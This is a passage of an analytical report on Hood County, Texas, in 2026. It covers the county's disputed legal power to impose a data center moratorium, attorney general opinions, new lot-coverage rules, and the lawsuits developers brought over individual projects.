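At the February hearing, one commissioner argued that the county has a duty to protect public health, which includes shielding residents from unchecked data center growth, The Texas Tribune reported. If that duty rests on the health statute, section 121.003, the argument is defeated by Colmenero's answer to Cooper that Franklin County could enforce health law but not make it. That answer does not defeat an argument from Subchapter K, which allows Hood County to "establish or amend" development regulations.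 The dispute is over whether those regulations may include a pause.

Colmenero's method can be applied to Hood County, although her road analysis doesn't transfer directly because the county wasn't using road powers to stop industrial projects. She identified the subject of each power, compared it with what the moratorium would stop, and concluded that the part of the moratorium that went beyond those powers was likely invalid. A judge using this method would start with the eight subjects on Hood County's list, such as lot coverage, building size and wastewater, and ask whether a halt to all industrial applications went beyond them.

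Hood County would do better on that comparison than Franklin County did. Roads are a small part of a solar farm, but the eight subjects cover much of what a developer has to describe in a concept plan. Hood County also had an existing approval process to suspend, and Colmenero said that a moratorium normally suspends such a process. The county's lawyers could argue that the power to create a review process includes the power to suspend it briefly while revising it.

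That argument is weakened because a county can have a review process without having the power to stop it. The 30-day deadline for concept plans, if it applies, is also hard to reconcile with an implied power to put off all decisions for six months. On balance, the opinion hurts Hood County's case, though much less than it hurts the case of a county without a Subchapter K. It does so because Colmenero read county powers strictly, as the Texas Supreme Court does.

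### How much weight courts give such opinions

When the opinion came out, Gary Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents who were suing to stop solar companies, told The Texas Tribune that an attorney general's opinion "has no legal effect whatsoever". He said he still believed the county could enforce a properly drafted moratorium.

He was right that the opinion didn't bind anyone as a judgment would, but Texas courts do take these opinions seriously. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2001) called them "merely advisory" but "entitled to careful consideration", and cited earlier decisions that described them as "highly persuasive" and due "great weight". It also noted that the opinion in that case matched the language of the statutes, and a court is more likely to follow an opinion when it reads the text the same way.

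A court can also step in when an official acts on an attorney general's opinion. In the 1999 case *Weaver v. Head*, a trial court had prohibited a sheriff from using such an opinion to justify arresting or prosecuting Head. On appeal, the judges repeated that these opinions are persuasive but do not bind the courts.

In *About Attorney General Opinions*, the Texas Attorney General's office likewise acknowledges that courts have the final word on what a law means, and adds that its opinions cannot resolve factual disputes. So in Hood County, even a favorable opinion could not establish that data centers threatened the watershed or that the county needed six months to write rules for them.

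An older page, the Texas Attorney General's *Legal Authority to Issue Opinions*, goes further, saying that people should presume an opinion states the law correctly until a later statute, court decision or attorney general's opinion displaces it. This presumption may matter more to a county official deciding how to vote than the courts' statements about how much weight opinions carry. The attorney general's office can also sue, so a commissioner who ignores an opinion risks a lawsuit from a state that has already set out its legal argument.

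Lawyers also relied on AC-0003 because no court had ruled directly on county moratoriums and it was the only state document that discussed them. Robert Paterson, the University of Texas land use professor, told The Texas Tribune (2026) in May that the extent of county authority was unclear because Texas lacked "a good test case".

The opinion does not analyze Subchapter K, however, so a court that adopted Colmenero's reading of the road and health statutes would still have to interpret Hood County's law with no analysis to defer to. County attorneys evidently did not think she had settled the matter. By late March 2026, the Texas Secretary of State had published notice of two new requests for opinions, one from Hood County and one from Delta County. Delta County, which cannot claim authority under Subchapter K, asked whether counties could impose moratoriums on certain energy and data facilities.

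## The second vote and the appeal to state officials

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after the first vote, Hood County's commissioners again rejected a moratorium 3–2, with the same members on each side. They also voted unanimously to ask Governor Greg Abbott for a special session of the legislature, and agreed to ask Paxton whether the county could impose a moratorium.

### What had changed since February 10

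The proposal had barely changed. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that it was still a six-month pause, during which the county would study the effects of data centers and other large projects on water, traffic, pollution and health. Public Citizen's *Hood County Again Rejects Data Center Moratorium* called it "the same moratorium".

The 14 days between the two meetings may have created a new legal problem. Subchapter K requires a newspaper notice more than 15 days before the hearing on a new development rule. A notice published after the first vote would have been too late, so the county would probably have had to rely on the February 10 hearing. If the moratorium had passed, a developer could have challenged it on that ground without disputing the county's power to impose one.

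Eagle brought the proposal back after Van Zandt County's commissioners adopted a moratorium on green-energy projects. Another county's vote can't give Hood County a power it lacks, and the Van Zandt proposal targeted battery-storage parts from countries such as China, Iran and North Korea, not data centers.

The supporters also had more political help. Slawson had published her letter defending the county's special status, and Cook came to the meeting.

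### Andrews's argument and the advice behind it

In a long speech against the moratorium, Andrews argued that the laws on counties contain "no expressed authority" for one, according to FOX 4's *Hood County once again rejects moratorium on data centers* (2026). He cited several court cases and warned that a moratorium would probably bring a lawsuit. He said he had been elected to represent his district but also had to follow the law.

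Texas Scorecard reported that he and Massingill relied on advice from Mills, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm. All three had concluded that the county could not impose a moratorium.

The law firm's advice deserves the most weight, because the county had hired it to explain what Subchapter K allows. Andrews read the firm's conclusion aloud, including the statement that "the Texas Legislature has not granted such authority", according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*. The part he read doesn't include the reasoning, so it is hard to tell how the firm dealt with implied powers.

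KERA News reported that Mills had told commissioners at their previous meeting, "I don't believe you have the authority to do a moratorium period."

The association's view carries less weight. Its published answer on solar moratoriums relies on the 2023 attorney general opinion, which did not interpret Subchapter K. If its advice to Hood County relied on the same opinion, it did not address the county's best argument.

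Andrews was right that no statute mentions a county moratorium. That rules out an express power but not an implied one, which his reported remarks don't address. His proposal to write new rules without a moratorium came close to the best answer.

KERA News raised another objection in its preview of the meeting, that the authority in Subchapter K may have been meant mainly for cities. This is a misreading, because the subchapter applies only to the unincorporated parts of Hood County, where no city governs.

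### The replies from Eagle and Cook

Eagle told Andrews that the question was undecided and that there was "a grey area here with this statute", because no other county has a Subchapter K. He also asked whether the county had a duty to protect a watershed that covers all of it. When Massingill raised the cost of a lawsuit, Eagle replied, "This needs to get down to the courthouse."

He had a point, because only a court can give a binding answer to the question, and a court was unlikely to rule on a moratorium that the county had never adopted. But local taxpayers would have to pay for a test case that the county's own lawyers expected to lose. Massingill reminded the audience of MARA's failed suit over the Mitchell Bend election. A county has to pay lawyers even when it wins.

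Cook recommended a shorter pause of four months. He said commissioners should use that time to withdraw their conditional approvals, draft development standards and appoint a committee to carry them out. He told them that their decision would have "a presumption of validity" and that the county had adopted a four-month moratorium before.

Neither point proves that the county had the power. Courts generally presume that a local rule is valid until someone shows otherwise, but that presumption doesn't give a county a power it was never granted. Cook may have been thinking of the 1999 moratorium on home building, which Leftwich had mentioned in January. If nobody challenged that moratorium in court, it shows only that the commissioners at the time believed they could adopt it.

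Withdrawing the conditional approvals would also have been risky, because Sailfish still had three days to supply the information the county had demanded, and state law protects projects already on file from later rules. Cook also had a political interest in the dispute, since his state Senate primary was about a week away.

### What the opponents offered instead

Andrews and Massingill proposed controlling data centers through ordinary regulations under Subchapter K, which commissioners planned to take up on March 10. Andrews said the county could change its rules so that data centers would not be "huge water sucking" projects that used up everyone's natural resources. This approach was legally safer than a moratorium because the statute lists water facilities among the subjects counties may regulate, but it would not affect plans developers filed before the new rules passed.

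Massingill also thought delay would help the county. He predicted that Sailfish would not be around in a year and a half, and that data center technology might be outdated within a year. He said that if the county made things difficult enough, at least one of the projects would fail for lack of investors. It was unwise for a county judge to say this in public, because a developer contesting a permit condition could quote it as evidence that the county meant the condition to stop the project rather than protect the watershed.

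When Andrews offered to march on the capitol steps in Austin with the residents, some of them called back, "Where were you?", because they had recently gone to a rally there. After the vote, many in the audience chanted "resign".

Alex Wolf, a martial arts instructor from Granbury, had brought a petition with more than 200 signatures asking Andrews and Wilson to step down. He told the Star-Telegram that he had first wanted a recall petition but found that Texas does not allow voters to recall county commissioners. Andrews and Wilson represent precincts 1 and 3, whose seats are normally filled in presidential election years, so neither was likely to face voters again until 2028.

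In its press release, Public Citizen blamed the legislature more than the commissioners. Beving said the commissioners felt they had to choose between protecting residents and avoiding a lawsuit, and that lawmakers unwilling to help should "at least get out of the way". Joanne Carcamo, of the residents' group Protect the Paluxy Valley, was less forgiving, saying the moratorium's three opponents would rather see wells go dry than risk a legal fight. That is unfair to Massingill and Andrews, who both wanted tighter rules, but she was right that they had declined to risk a lawsuit.

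### The resolution asking for a special session

The Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. Between sessions, only the governor can call it back, and he chooses the subjects it may consider. Without a special session, the county would have to wait until January 2027 for any new legal authority.

The commissioners took most of their text from a resolution that Greg Harrell, the Hood County Republican chair, had drafted. The State Republican Executive Committee, the governing board of the Texas Republican Party, had passed it unanimously within the previous three weeks, on February 7.

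The county's version went further than its model in one respect. According to Texas Scorecard, the party opposed additional data centers that evaporate large amounts of water in cooling towers. The Hood County Commissioners Court's *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* opposed additional data centers anywhere in Texas, whatever their cooling system, until "comprehensive, enforceable safeguards" were in place.

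They asked for legislation that would:

- require developers to disclose their expected electricity and water demand to planning authorities and the public before final approval;
- bar approval of any project without a rigorous independent assessment of its effects on the grid and regional water supplies;
- make state agencies set standards for data centers, such as water-efficient cooling or the use of reclaimed water;
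- give counties, cities and other local bodies a way to "participate meaningfully in land and resource use decisions".

The first would have helped Hood County immediately, since most of the concept plans there included no estimate of power use. The second would itself work as a pause, because no project could go ahead until the assessment was complete.

The last request is surprisingly weak, given that Massingill had said he wanted the legislature to let counties adopt moratoriums. The resolution contains no such request. A right to "participate meaningfully" could mean a vote on a project or just a chance to comment at a state hearing. This vagueness probably made it easier for all five commissioners to agree. The resolution also doesn't mention Subchapter K, so it leaves open whether the county already had the power to impose a moratorium.

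The commissioners sent copies to Abbott, the lieutenant governor, Slawson, Virdell, two state senators and several utility and water agencies. Bettencourt was not on the list, although any bill on county powers would probably go to his committee.

Eagle asked Cook at the meeting how likely a special session was. "Until he makes a call, it's not happening," Cook said. In August, Abbott acted on data centers through state regulators.

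Matthew Wilson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, told KERA News before the vote that counties are "entirely subservient to state government" and that residents' best leverage might be political. He expected data centers to become a major issue if people saw their water and power rates rise because of them. Other counties were making similar appeals. In May, commissioners in neighboring Somervell County unanimously approved a resolution against new data centers and a letter asking lawmakers for more regulation.

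### The question to the attorney general

Mills had sent the request for an opinion on February 23, the day before the meeting. He asked whether Subchapter K allows Hood County to impose a moratorium and, if so, for how long.

Mills first asked what the county's own statute allows, the issue that the 2023 opinion on solar moratoriums had left open. That was a better question than the one KERA News had described in its preview, which was whether the county could act "beyond the expressed provisions" of the Local Government Code. The answer to that would very likely be "no". His second question was also useful, because an argument that can't justify a six-month halt might still justify a much shorter one.

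The attorney general's office numbered the request RQ-0633-KP. The Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests* (2026) listed it on February 27, and the state's official journal, the Texas Register, published it on March 27 under the heading "Whether Hood County may declare a moratorium on industrial development". In that notice, the Texas Attorney General's *Requests for Opinions* (2026), the office asked for briefs by March 26, the day before the notice was published.

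Delta County, in northeast Texas, had a parallel request, RQ-0634-KP, in the same issue. Its county attorney, Edgar J. Garrett Jr., asked seven questions about moratoriums on data centers, data mining, and solar, wind, battery storage and other clean energy projects. He asked whether counties have any "express, direct and specifically granted" authority to adopt a temporary, conditional or indefinite moratorium, according to a summary from the Texas Association of Counties.

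Garrett's wording makes his questions easier to answer. The office could reply, as it nearly did in 2023, that no statute expressly grants such a power, without discussing implied powers. That answer would not decide Hood County's case, but people would probably cite it against the county anyway, as Bettencourt and Patterson did with the solar opinion.

Hood County's request was still pending on August 11, 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026). A list of new opinions that the Texas Association of Counties published on August 3 did not include an answer to Delta County either. The one opinion listed concerned commissioners' authority over other elected officials' employees.

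Section 402.042 of the Government Code gives the attorney general 180 days to issue an opinion, unless the office tells the requester in writing that the opinion will be late or will not be issued. Counting from February 23, the deadline fell around August 22. On August 11, day 169, the opinion was not yet late, and the office had taken longer, 176 days, to answer Franklin County's solar question.

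A six-month moratorium adopted on February 24 would have ended in late August. The county spent nearly that whole period waiting to learn whether it could impose one, and developers could keep filing plans in the meantime.

A favorable opinion would mainly protect the county from the state. Bettencourt had asked the attorney general's office, which writes the opinion, to investigate counties, and it would look odd if Paxton sued Hood County for something he had just called legal. Developers could still sue, because the opinion would not bind them or the courts. An unfavorable opinion would probably end the matter unless one of the three opponents changed sides, since Andrews and Massingill already thought the county lacked the power.

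### Paxton's Senate campaign

Paxton was running for the U.S. Senate while the request was pending. He had beaten the incumbent, John Cornyn, in the Republican runoff in May. His Democratic opponent, James Talarico, a state representative from Austin, called for more regulation of data centers.

In August the Washington news outlet NOTUS examined federal campaign finance reports and found at least $448,000 in donations to Paxton's political operation from executives and political committees of companies that build, run or invest in data centers. The total, in NOTUS's *Ken Paxton’s Political Operation Rakes In Data Center Donations*, runs through June and covers his campaign, his leadership committee, joint fundraising committees and a super PAC that supported him. (A super PAC can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate.)

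Four donors gave $350,000, or 78% of the total, between May 19 and June 30. SAGO Energy, whose owner supplies energy to data centers, gave $100,000. Laurie Harrison, the executive director of a company with a data center business in its portfolio, and Charles Saulsbury Jr., whose engineering and construction company works on data centers, also gave $100,000 each. William Kent, the head of another construction company, gave the super PAC $50,000.

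The total depends on a broad definition of the industry. It includes $5,000 from the political committee of Valero, an oil refiner that has one data center outside San Antonio. Companies like that have many reasons to support a Republican Senate candidate. NOTUS also did not name any donors from Sailfish or Pacifico, the developers of Hood County's best-known projects.

Paxton's critics linked the donations to the unanswered request. The Texas Democrats accused him of "stalling for six months" while communities like Hood County asked about local control, in *Ken Paxton Rakes In Data Center Donations as Texans Turn Against Industry*. Brian Crawford, who owns property near the Comanche Circle site, told KERA he assumed the donations went "hand-in-hand" with Paxton's lack of response.

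The public evidence doesn't establish that. The largest gifts came three to four months after Mills sent his question, and the office was still within its usual response time when the party made the accusation. But Paxton had an obvious conflict of interest, because he was raising money from an industry with a stake in a legal question before his office. Any ruling would have angered either his donors or rural Republican voters. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, told NOTUS that Paxton was probably "trying to stay out of controversy", which would explain the silence without any promise to donors.

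Technology industry money also went to the other side. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who has invested in data centers and spoken in favor of them, gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Talarico, more than twenty times the Paxton total. Talarico still wanted to repeal the state sales tax exemption for data centers and pay Americans a share of the industry's profits.

Neither Paxton's campaign nor his office answered NOTUS. A campaign spokesperson, Madison Cercy, told KERA that his "standard hasn't changed," that he was focused on protecting Texas families, water and the grid, and that he would soon release a policy plan. Her reply, as reported, did not explain why Hood County was still waiting.

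Paxton made his fullest public remarks in a May interview with the business podcast Valuetainment. He called the issue complicated, and said the United States must not lose to China but that he had "a lot of sensitivity" for communities that didn't want data centers next door. He said the matter "needs to be decided by local communities", possibly with input from state officials. This political position is closer to Eagle's than to Bettencourt's, but Paxton could hold it and still conclude that the legislature hasn't authorized counties to make those decisions.

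On August 24 Paxton released a four-point plan, which he said followed months of listening to Texans and national security experts. Barker (2026) reports in *Paxton rolls out data center plan; Talarico questions his motives* that Democrats questioned his motives. A campaign plan has no legal force, so it could not substitute for an opinion.

When NOTUS published its findings, recent polls had Talarico slightly ahead of Paxton in the Senate race, while the Cook Political Report rated it as leaning Republican. Whatever the result in November, Paxton's term as attorney general ends in January 2027, and his successor will inherit any request that is still open.

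### What Abbott and legislative leaders have proposed

In early August, Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and the state's main grid operator to audit every data center seeking a connection to the grid, and halted approvals until they finished, The Texas Tribune reported. The audits were to cover electricity, water use and effects on nearby communities.

The order resembles the independent assessment that Hood County's commissioners requested in February, and in effect it is a statewide pause. But Abbott stopped new grid connections, while the county's proposal would have stopped the county from accepting development plans. Developers can therefore keep moving through county review during the pause, and a data center that generates all its own power doesn't need a connection. Sailfish and Pacifico both planned to generate power on site, though Comanche Circle would also draw on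 the grid.

According to *A long game* (Larned, 2026), the pause was still in place in October, but it was uncertain how long it would last. In Lubbock, where the city council had begun the process for its own moratorium in September, one council member wanted to wait. A city must let two years pass before repeating a moratorium, and he thought the coming legislative session might change the rules.

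Miller wants a temporary statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers while the state studies their effects on the grid, water and farmland, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026). Abbott has asked lawmakers to consider repealing the sales tax exemption, as Talarico also proposed. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, had told senators to examine the exemption, which will cost the state $3.2 billion over two years. The leaders of both chambers also told their members to weigh the economic benefits of data centers against their effects on communities, water and power.

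Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans*, reported in August that Republicans and Democrats alike wanted limits on data centers' water and power use, but that divisions among state leaders had held back regulation. Super PACs aligned with AI companies put about $4.2 million into the Texas primaries, nearly all of it for Republicans.

Even the existing rules are hard to enforce. By October, Abbott and Paxton were both promising to crack down on data centers, most of which had failed to report their water use to the state. But the penalties are light, according to *Texas’ crackdown on data centers exposes limits of state law* (Martinez and Ford, 2026). The disclosure law that Hood County requested would therefore need much stronger penalties to work.

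None of these proposals would let a county pause development. Repealing the tax exemption might make some projects unprofitable, and a statewide moratorium would stop them for a time, but both would leave the decision with the state. The legislators who have spoken directly about county power disagree about what to do in the session that opens in January 2027. Slawson wants new tools for local officials, while Bettencourt has threatened a bill to spell out the limits on counties. As a committee chair, he is also well placed to hold up any bill that would expand county power.

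## Decisions and lawsuits over single projects

On March 10, 2026, two weeks after the second moratorium vote, the commissioners adopted permanent rules for data centers and other large industrial projects. At the same meeting they threw out the concept plan for Fort Spunky. From then on the county dealt with data centers one at a time, and by June most of the developers had sued or threatened to.

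A moratorium was still possible that morning. The county's hearing notice, reproduced in NoticeRegistry's *Public hearing on development permit regulations and industrial development moratorium*, covered changes to the development rules and a moratorium on industrial development, including data centers and battery storage. This time the county cited two state laws on critical infrastructure and did not mention Subchapter K. One, the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021, restricts infrastructure agreements with companies and officials from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Van Zandt County had used a similar rationale in February. The act would have been a poor basis for stopping a project with no ties to those countries. News reports of the meeting mention no vote on the moratorium.

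### The March rules

All five members of the court voted for the new rules. They apply to AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines, power plants and battery storage, and to any other "large industrial user" that the development director or the commissioners decide to include. According to Texas Scorecard and The Texas Tribune, a developer must now:

- show that it has enough water committed to the project;
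- protect the physical environment, particularly water quality;
- file a complete concept plan for all power generation, including backup power and energy storage;
- disclose energy use, infrastructure needs and effects on drainage;
- certify that the project complies with the 2021 infrastructure act;
- cover no more than 10% of the property with buildings, parking lots and other structures, down from 50%.

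The 10% cap is by far the strictest of these. A developer used to need two acres of land for every acre it built on or paved, and now needs ten. Sailfish's *Concept Plan, Comanche Circle* (2025) shows between 688 and 962 acres of hard surface, which is within the old limit of about 1,050 acres for that site but well above the new limit, which would be 210 acres.

The cap also has the best legal footing of the new rules, because *Development Regulations Generally*, in the Texas Local Government Code, lists lot coverage among the things the county may regulate. A developer could still argue that the county is really regulating land use. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, made that easier to argue when he told the Tribune that the strategy was to make them strict enough "so none of them come, no more come in".

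Mills told the commissioners that the rules were not "bulletproof" but were stronger than the moratorium proposal, and that they would be permanent. He was probably right that they were stronger, since the county no longer needed an implied power for its main restriction. The catch-all for other "large industrial" users is weaker, because a company may not learn until after it files that the rules apply to it.

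The timing might give developers another argument. Govly's *Commissioner's Court March 4, 2026* (2026) reports that commissioners told the development director on March 4 to add state fire codes and infrastructure protection law to the rules, with a hearing to follow on March 10. Under Subchapter K, the newspaper notice for that hearing had to appear by February 22. A notice that early could have covered rule changes in general terms, but it could not have described the changes commissioners requested on March 4.

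### Fort Spunky

Pacifico Energy wanted both its own power plant and 100 megawatts from the grid for Fort Spunky. Commissioners first took up the plan on January 27. A motion to deny it failed, and they approved it with environmental and infrastructure conditions, according to Citizen Portal's *Hood County commissioners split then conditionally approve Pacifico concept plan* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting.

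The plan named the Acton Municipal Utility District as the main source of water. After the district's board refused on February 18 to serve the project, Samuelson put the plan back on the commissioners' agenda.

Kevin Pratt, Pacifico's chief operating officer, told them on March 10 that residents' fears were "all detached from reality" and that the commissioners court kept changing its requirements. Michael Bass, the company's lawyer, said it was willing to set up its own utility. Samuelson asked where that utility would get its water, and Pratt said the site had enough wells. But Doug Shaw, who manages the groundwater district, confirmed that his board would have the final say on industrial wells even if two state agencies approved the utility. Samuelson invited Pratt to resubmit the plan once Pacifico had a definite source of water. Pratt replied that he didn't think a court of law would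 look kindly on that.

Mills warned that rejecting the plan would put the county "on the brink of immediate litigation". After a closed session, the commissioners rejected the plan 3–2.

If Eagle and Samuelson both voted to reject, as seems likely, one of the moratorium's three opponents joined them, but the news reports don't say which. It may have been Massingill. Texas Scorecard reports that he noted his reluctance when he made his remark about being "all in for litigation", which would fit someone who had just voted to reject against his own instincts or someone who had just lost the vote.

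The commissioners probably switched because in March they had a written plan that relied on a water supplier and a refusal from that supplier, while in February they had only general fears about water.

Pacifico sued about three weeks later through the law firm Husch Blackwell. It called the decision "unlawful and premature" and claimed that the county had no legal power to deny the project over water. It asked the court to block the county's actions and award at least $250,000. Texas plaintiffs have to state which broad range of damages they seek, and $250,000 is one of the dividing lines, so the figure is probably not an estimate of Pacifico's losses.

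The county had some power over water, contrary to the claim that it had none. Water facilities are one of the eight subjects in Subchapter K, and the county's existing regulations listed inadequate public facilities as a ground for denial. The "premature" argument is better, because a concept plan is only the first stage of review, the groundwater district had not ruled on any wells, and the county had already given conditional approval.

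The county strengthened that argument in June, when its outside lawyers advised commissioners considering Comanche Circle that the county's rules don't require much of the engineering detail residents wanted until a later stage. Pacifico can ask why it had to settle its water supply in March when Sailfish did not have to in June. The county can answer that Pacifico's chosen supplier had turned it down. But Feild reported that Fernandez told commissioners in January that the neighboring county had already rejected Sailfish's plan for getting water, too.

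The lawsuit was still pending in June, according to the Tribune. Baxtel's *Big Digital Energy* lists Fort Spunky's plan as revoked and the developer as suing. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### Amazon's Project Spectrum

Amazon Web Services proposed 21 buildings near the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, which would supply the electricity. On January 29 commissioners asked the company for a drainage plan, traffic assessments, an endangered species report and information on water use.

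Amazon's lawyer Jonathan Vinson called the information Amazon had supplied "voluntary" and told the commissioners that the company was exempt from their regulations, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County OKs plans for Amazon data center*. On May 21, another Amazon lawyer, Suzan Kedron, had sent Mills a letter demanding that the county cease and desist from regulating beyond its authority. She argued that the project was industrial and not meant for public use, and that Amazon should be free to file its site development plan.

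Five days later the commissioners voted 3–0 to let the project proceed. Andrews said it met the county's requirements and that members could not reject a project just because they didn't like it. Eagle and Samuelson were absent, and several people asked the court to wait for them. The site is in Samuelson's precinct. The court needed three members present to vote, and Massingill had come in from medical leave, without his doctor's clearance, so that it could approve the payroll.

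The county approved the plan and so avoided a ruling on Amazon's claim to be exempt. That claim is hard to reconcile with Subchapter K, which covers subjects including lot coverage and building size and makes no exception for industry. Amazon has a stronger argument if it means only that the statute doesn't mention concept plans. The county would then have to show that its power to regulate those subjects implies a power to require a plan, which is much easier than showing that it implies a power to impose a moratorium.

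### Comanche Circle

Sailfish had to provide the technical information that commissioners demanded in January and explain how the project would avoid altering the area's rural character, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. It is hard to see how a 2,100-acre data center campus could meet the second condition, or which part of Subchapter K would let the county impose it. Andrews had defended conditional approval as a way to "put some teeth in this thing".

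The deadline passed on February 27 without a final vote. On April 6 Hughes sent the county a letter arguing that it had no power to require a concept plan and should never have made Sailfish submit one. He later told the Tribune that political opposition to data centers "does not create new county powers."

He took a more modest position in a second letter on June 1. He wrote that Sailfish had met all the requirements for a concept plan, that many of the county's conditions belonged at the site development stage, and that he would sue if the county did not approve the plan unconditionally. This argument was much easier for the commissioners to accept because it let them keep their power to review later plans.

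Dozens of residents spoke against the project on June 9. Joanne Thomas asked the court to deny the plan or "at the absolute bare minimum" hold Sailfish to its conditions, Rivas Valenzuela reported. Brian Crawford wanted commissioners to rescind the conditional approval, as they had done with Fort Spunky. Others criticized Hughes for not attending. He said he feared for his safety, and he posted jokes and complaints in the livestream comments during the meeting. Mills shouted "Not a dime" when a woman asked commissioners how much they were getting paid.

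The commissioners approved the plan 3–1, without conditions. Samuelson dissented. Eagle was absent, but his vote would not have changed the result. The majority concluded that they lacked sufficient grounds under county rules and state law to deny the project at this stage. They relied on their outside lawyers, who described a multi-step process with most of the engineering still to come.

Andrews and Mills also pointed to Hill County, which had just rescinded its own moratorium after a developer sued. Mills told the audience that Texas law had been "very pro-development" for decades.

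All three members who had opposed the moratorium voted for Sailfish in June, so whoever cast the third vote against Pacifico in March must have voted for Sailfish. The commissioners may have seen a legal difference between the two projects, but they had also watched Pacifico sue within weeks and Hill County back down. The legal advice was sound within its limits. But if it was right, several of the January conditions had asked for too much too early, and the residents who waited five months for the county to enforce them had reason to feel misled.

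Sailfish still can't build. It must get a site development plan through further reviews of engineering, drainage, water, wastewater and the environment.

### Projects Red and Yellow and the 30-day deadline

Starwood Digital Ventures presented Project Red, a plan for several buildings on 139 acres, to commissioners on March 4. Construction would take three to five years. Residents objected to the noise, traffic and water use. According to Govly's summary of the hearing, the court "moved to deny" the plan because of its traffic analysis. The Tribune, however, reports that commissioners twice delayed votes on Red and its larger neighbor, Project Yellow. The Tribune's version is more likely to be right, because the developers later sued over the county's failure to act. Perhaps someone made a motion to deny that never passed.

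The Tribune also reports that commissioners would not vote on either project until it complied with the new regulations. This was legally risky for Project Red. Its plan was before the commissioners court on March 4, six days before the new rules, so Chapter 245 probably entitled it to the old ones. Project Red could cover about 70 acres of the site under the old rules but only 14 under the new ones.

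National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital sued over the delay. The two companies predicted $3 billion in added tax revenue for the county. That is nearly as much as the industry says all Texas data centers paid in state and local taxes in 2023, so the prediction is believable only if it covers many years.

They argued that the Local Government Code gives a county 30 days to act on a development plan, and that the plan is automatically approved if the county misses the deadline. The deadline appears to come from Chapter 232, which covers county subdivision rules. The county answered that Chapter 231, which contains Subchapter K, authorized its review process, and that a concept plan was not a "development plan" under the law that set the deadline.

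District Judge Bryan Bufkin accepted the county's argument on July 21, 2026. He granted a plea to the jurisdiction, a defendant's claim that the court has no power to hear the case, and dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the companies can't bring it again in the same form. A Texas county is generally immune from suit unless a statute provides otherwise. That is probably why a dispute over a definition could end the case before trial, since the county had no duty the companies could enforce if the 30-day law did not cover concept plans.

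According to KTTZ, the definition lists preliminary plats, site plans, general plans, land development applications and site development plans, but not concept plans. The developers' best argument on appeal is that a concept plan is a "general plan" or a "land development application" under another name. The county can reply that legislators wrote a specific list and left concept plans off it.

The ruling also contradicted Fernandez's January advice that the 30-day limit applied to concept plans. Under that advice, the county had missed the deadline even for Comanche Circle. It stamped the plan as received on December 3 and voted 41 days later, though it might have argued that the 30 days begin only when an application is complete.

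Laura Crawford, a co-founder of Protect the Paluxy Valley, called the dismissal "a big win for us". The win was useful, but the judge only interpreted a statute and ruled on procedure. He did not decide whether the county may reject a data center, apply the 10% cap to a plan already on file or impose a moratorium, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. A caption in KERA's report went too far in saying that the judge had granted the county "broader authority". Texas Policy Research, which has little sympathy for county regulation, read the ruling more narrowly and more accurately.

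The ruling also does not clearly protect the county at the next stage. Hood County calls the document that follows a concept plan a "site development plan," a term that is on the statutory list. Sailfish and Amazon could therefore file their site development plans and claim the 30-day deadline under the same definition on which the county won the case.

The companies appealed to the Second Court of Appeals in Fort Worth. The appeal was pending in late August, and no decision had been reported by early December. If the appeals court holds that the deadline applies, Red and Yellow could end up with approved concept plans without the conditions that commissioners might have attached.

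### Lawsuits outside the plan reviews

The earlier suit against the county concerned the vote to create the city of Mitchell Bend rather than a development plan. MARA Holdings, which owns the Bitcoin mine, and eight unnamed plaintiffs filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Declaratory Judgment* (2025) against the county, Massingill, Mills and the elections administrator, Stephanie Cooper. They alleged that the officials knew the petition for the vote was illegal and let it go ahead, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents fighting Bitcoin mining plant now face another obstacle*. The suit failed, but it shows that a company may sue the county for allowing something as well as for blocking it.

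KERA News' *Granbury residents sue city over data center plan* (2026) reports that four property owners sued Granbury city leaders on April 6 over Project Patriot and the annexation of Knox Ranch, alleging violations of the Texas Open Meetings Act. In *Granbury residents sue to revive recall effort over data centers*, Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reports that residents asked a Fort Worth appeals court in August to order recall elections for the mayor and four council members, after the city had rejected their petitions. Neither case is about the county's powers, but if a judge voided the annexation, the Project Patriot site would be unincorporated again and the county's rules would apply there.

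### Project review compared with a pause

The moratorium would not have applied to the projects that residents knew best. Commissioners had voted on Comanche Circle, Fort Spunky and Project Spectrum before February 10, and the draft order exempted complete applications already on file. Case-by-case review delayed all three. Comanche Circle waited 188 days from filing to unconditional approval, a week longer than the proposed moratorium. Project Spectrum waited almost four months after the county set its conditions, and Fort Spunky lost its approval.

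Not all of these delays held up construction. Sailfish still needed its groundwater permits, so the five months at the concept stage may have set construction back only slightly.

A pause would have worked better for projects that developers had not yet filed, but only briefly. The new rules came four weeks after the first vote, and anyone who filed in those weeks could claim the earlier 50% limit on lot coverage. From March 10 on, the new 10% cap did more to discourage new projects than a pause ending in August would have.

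The county did not finish the broader rewrite of its rules in that time. Govly's *Development commission meeting June 18, 2026* (2026) describes the engineering firm Freese and Nichols as still working on the strategic plan and permit regulations, with the commission reviewing a timeline for drafts. Apparently no draft was finished four months into the period the pause would have covered. Unless the work had gone faster under a moratorium, the county would have wanted an extension in August, which its order did not provide for.

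Project review brought at least two lawsuits and two threats from developers. A moratorium might have brought one suit from the state and a few from companies. But each suit over a plan involves one decision about one site, whereas in Hill County a single developer asked for $100 million over a general moratorium. Hill County's commissioners have since moved toward Hood County's approach by replacing their moratorium on June 4 with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

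Litigation can also push a local government to give up a case it might have won. Texas Standard's *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* describes a Michigan town that limited data centers, came under legal pressure from a developer and settled, allowing the facility to go ahead. Hood County approved Comanche Circle eight days after Hughes's threat to sue and never tested his claims in court.

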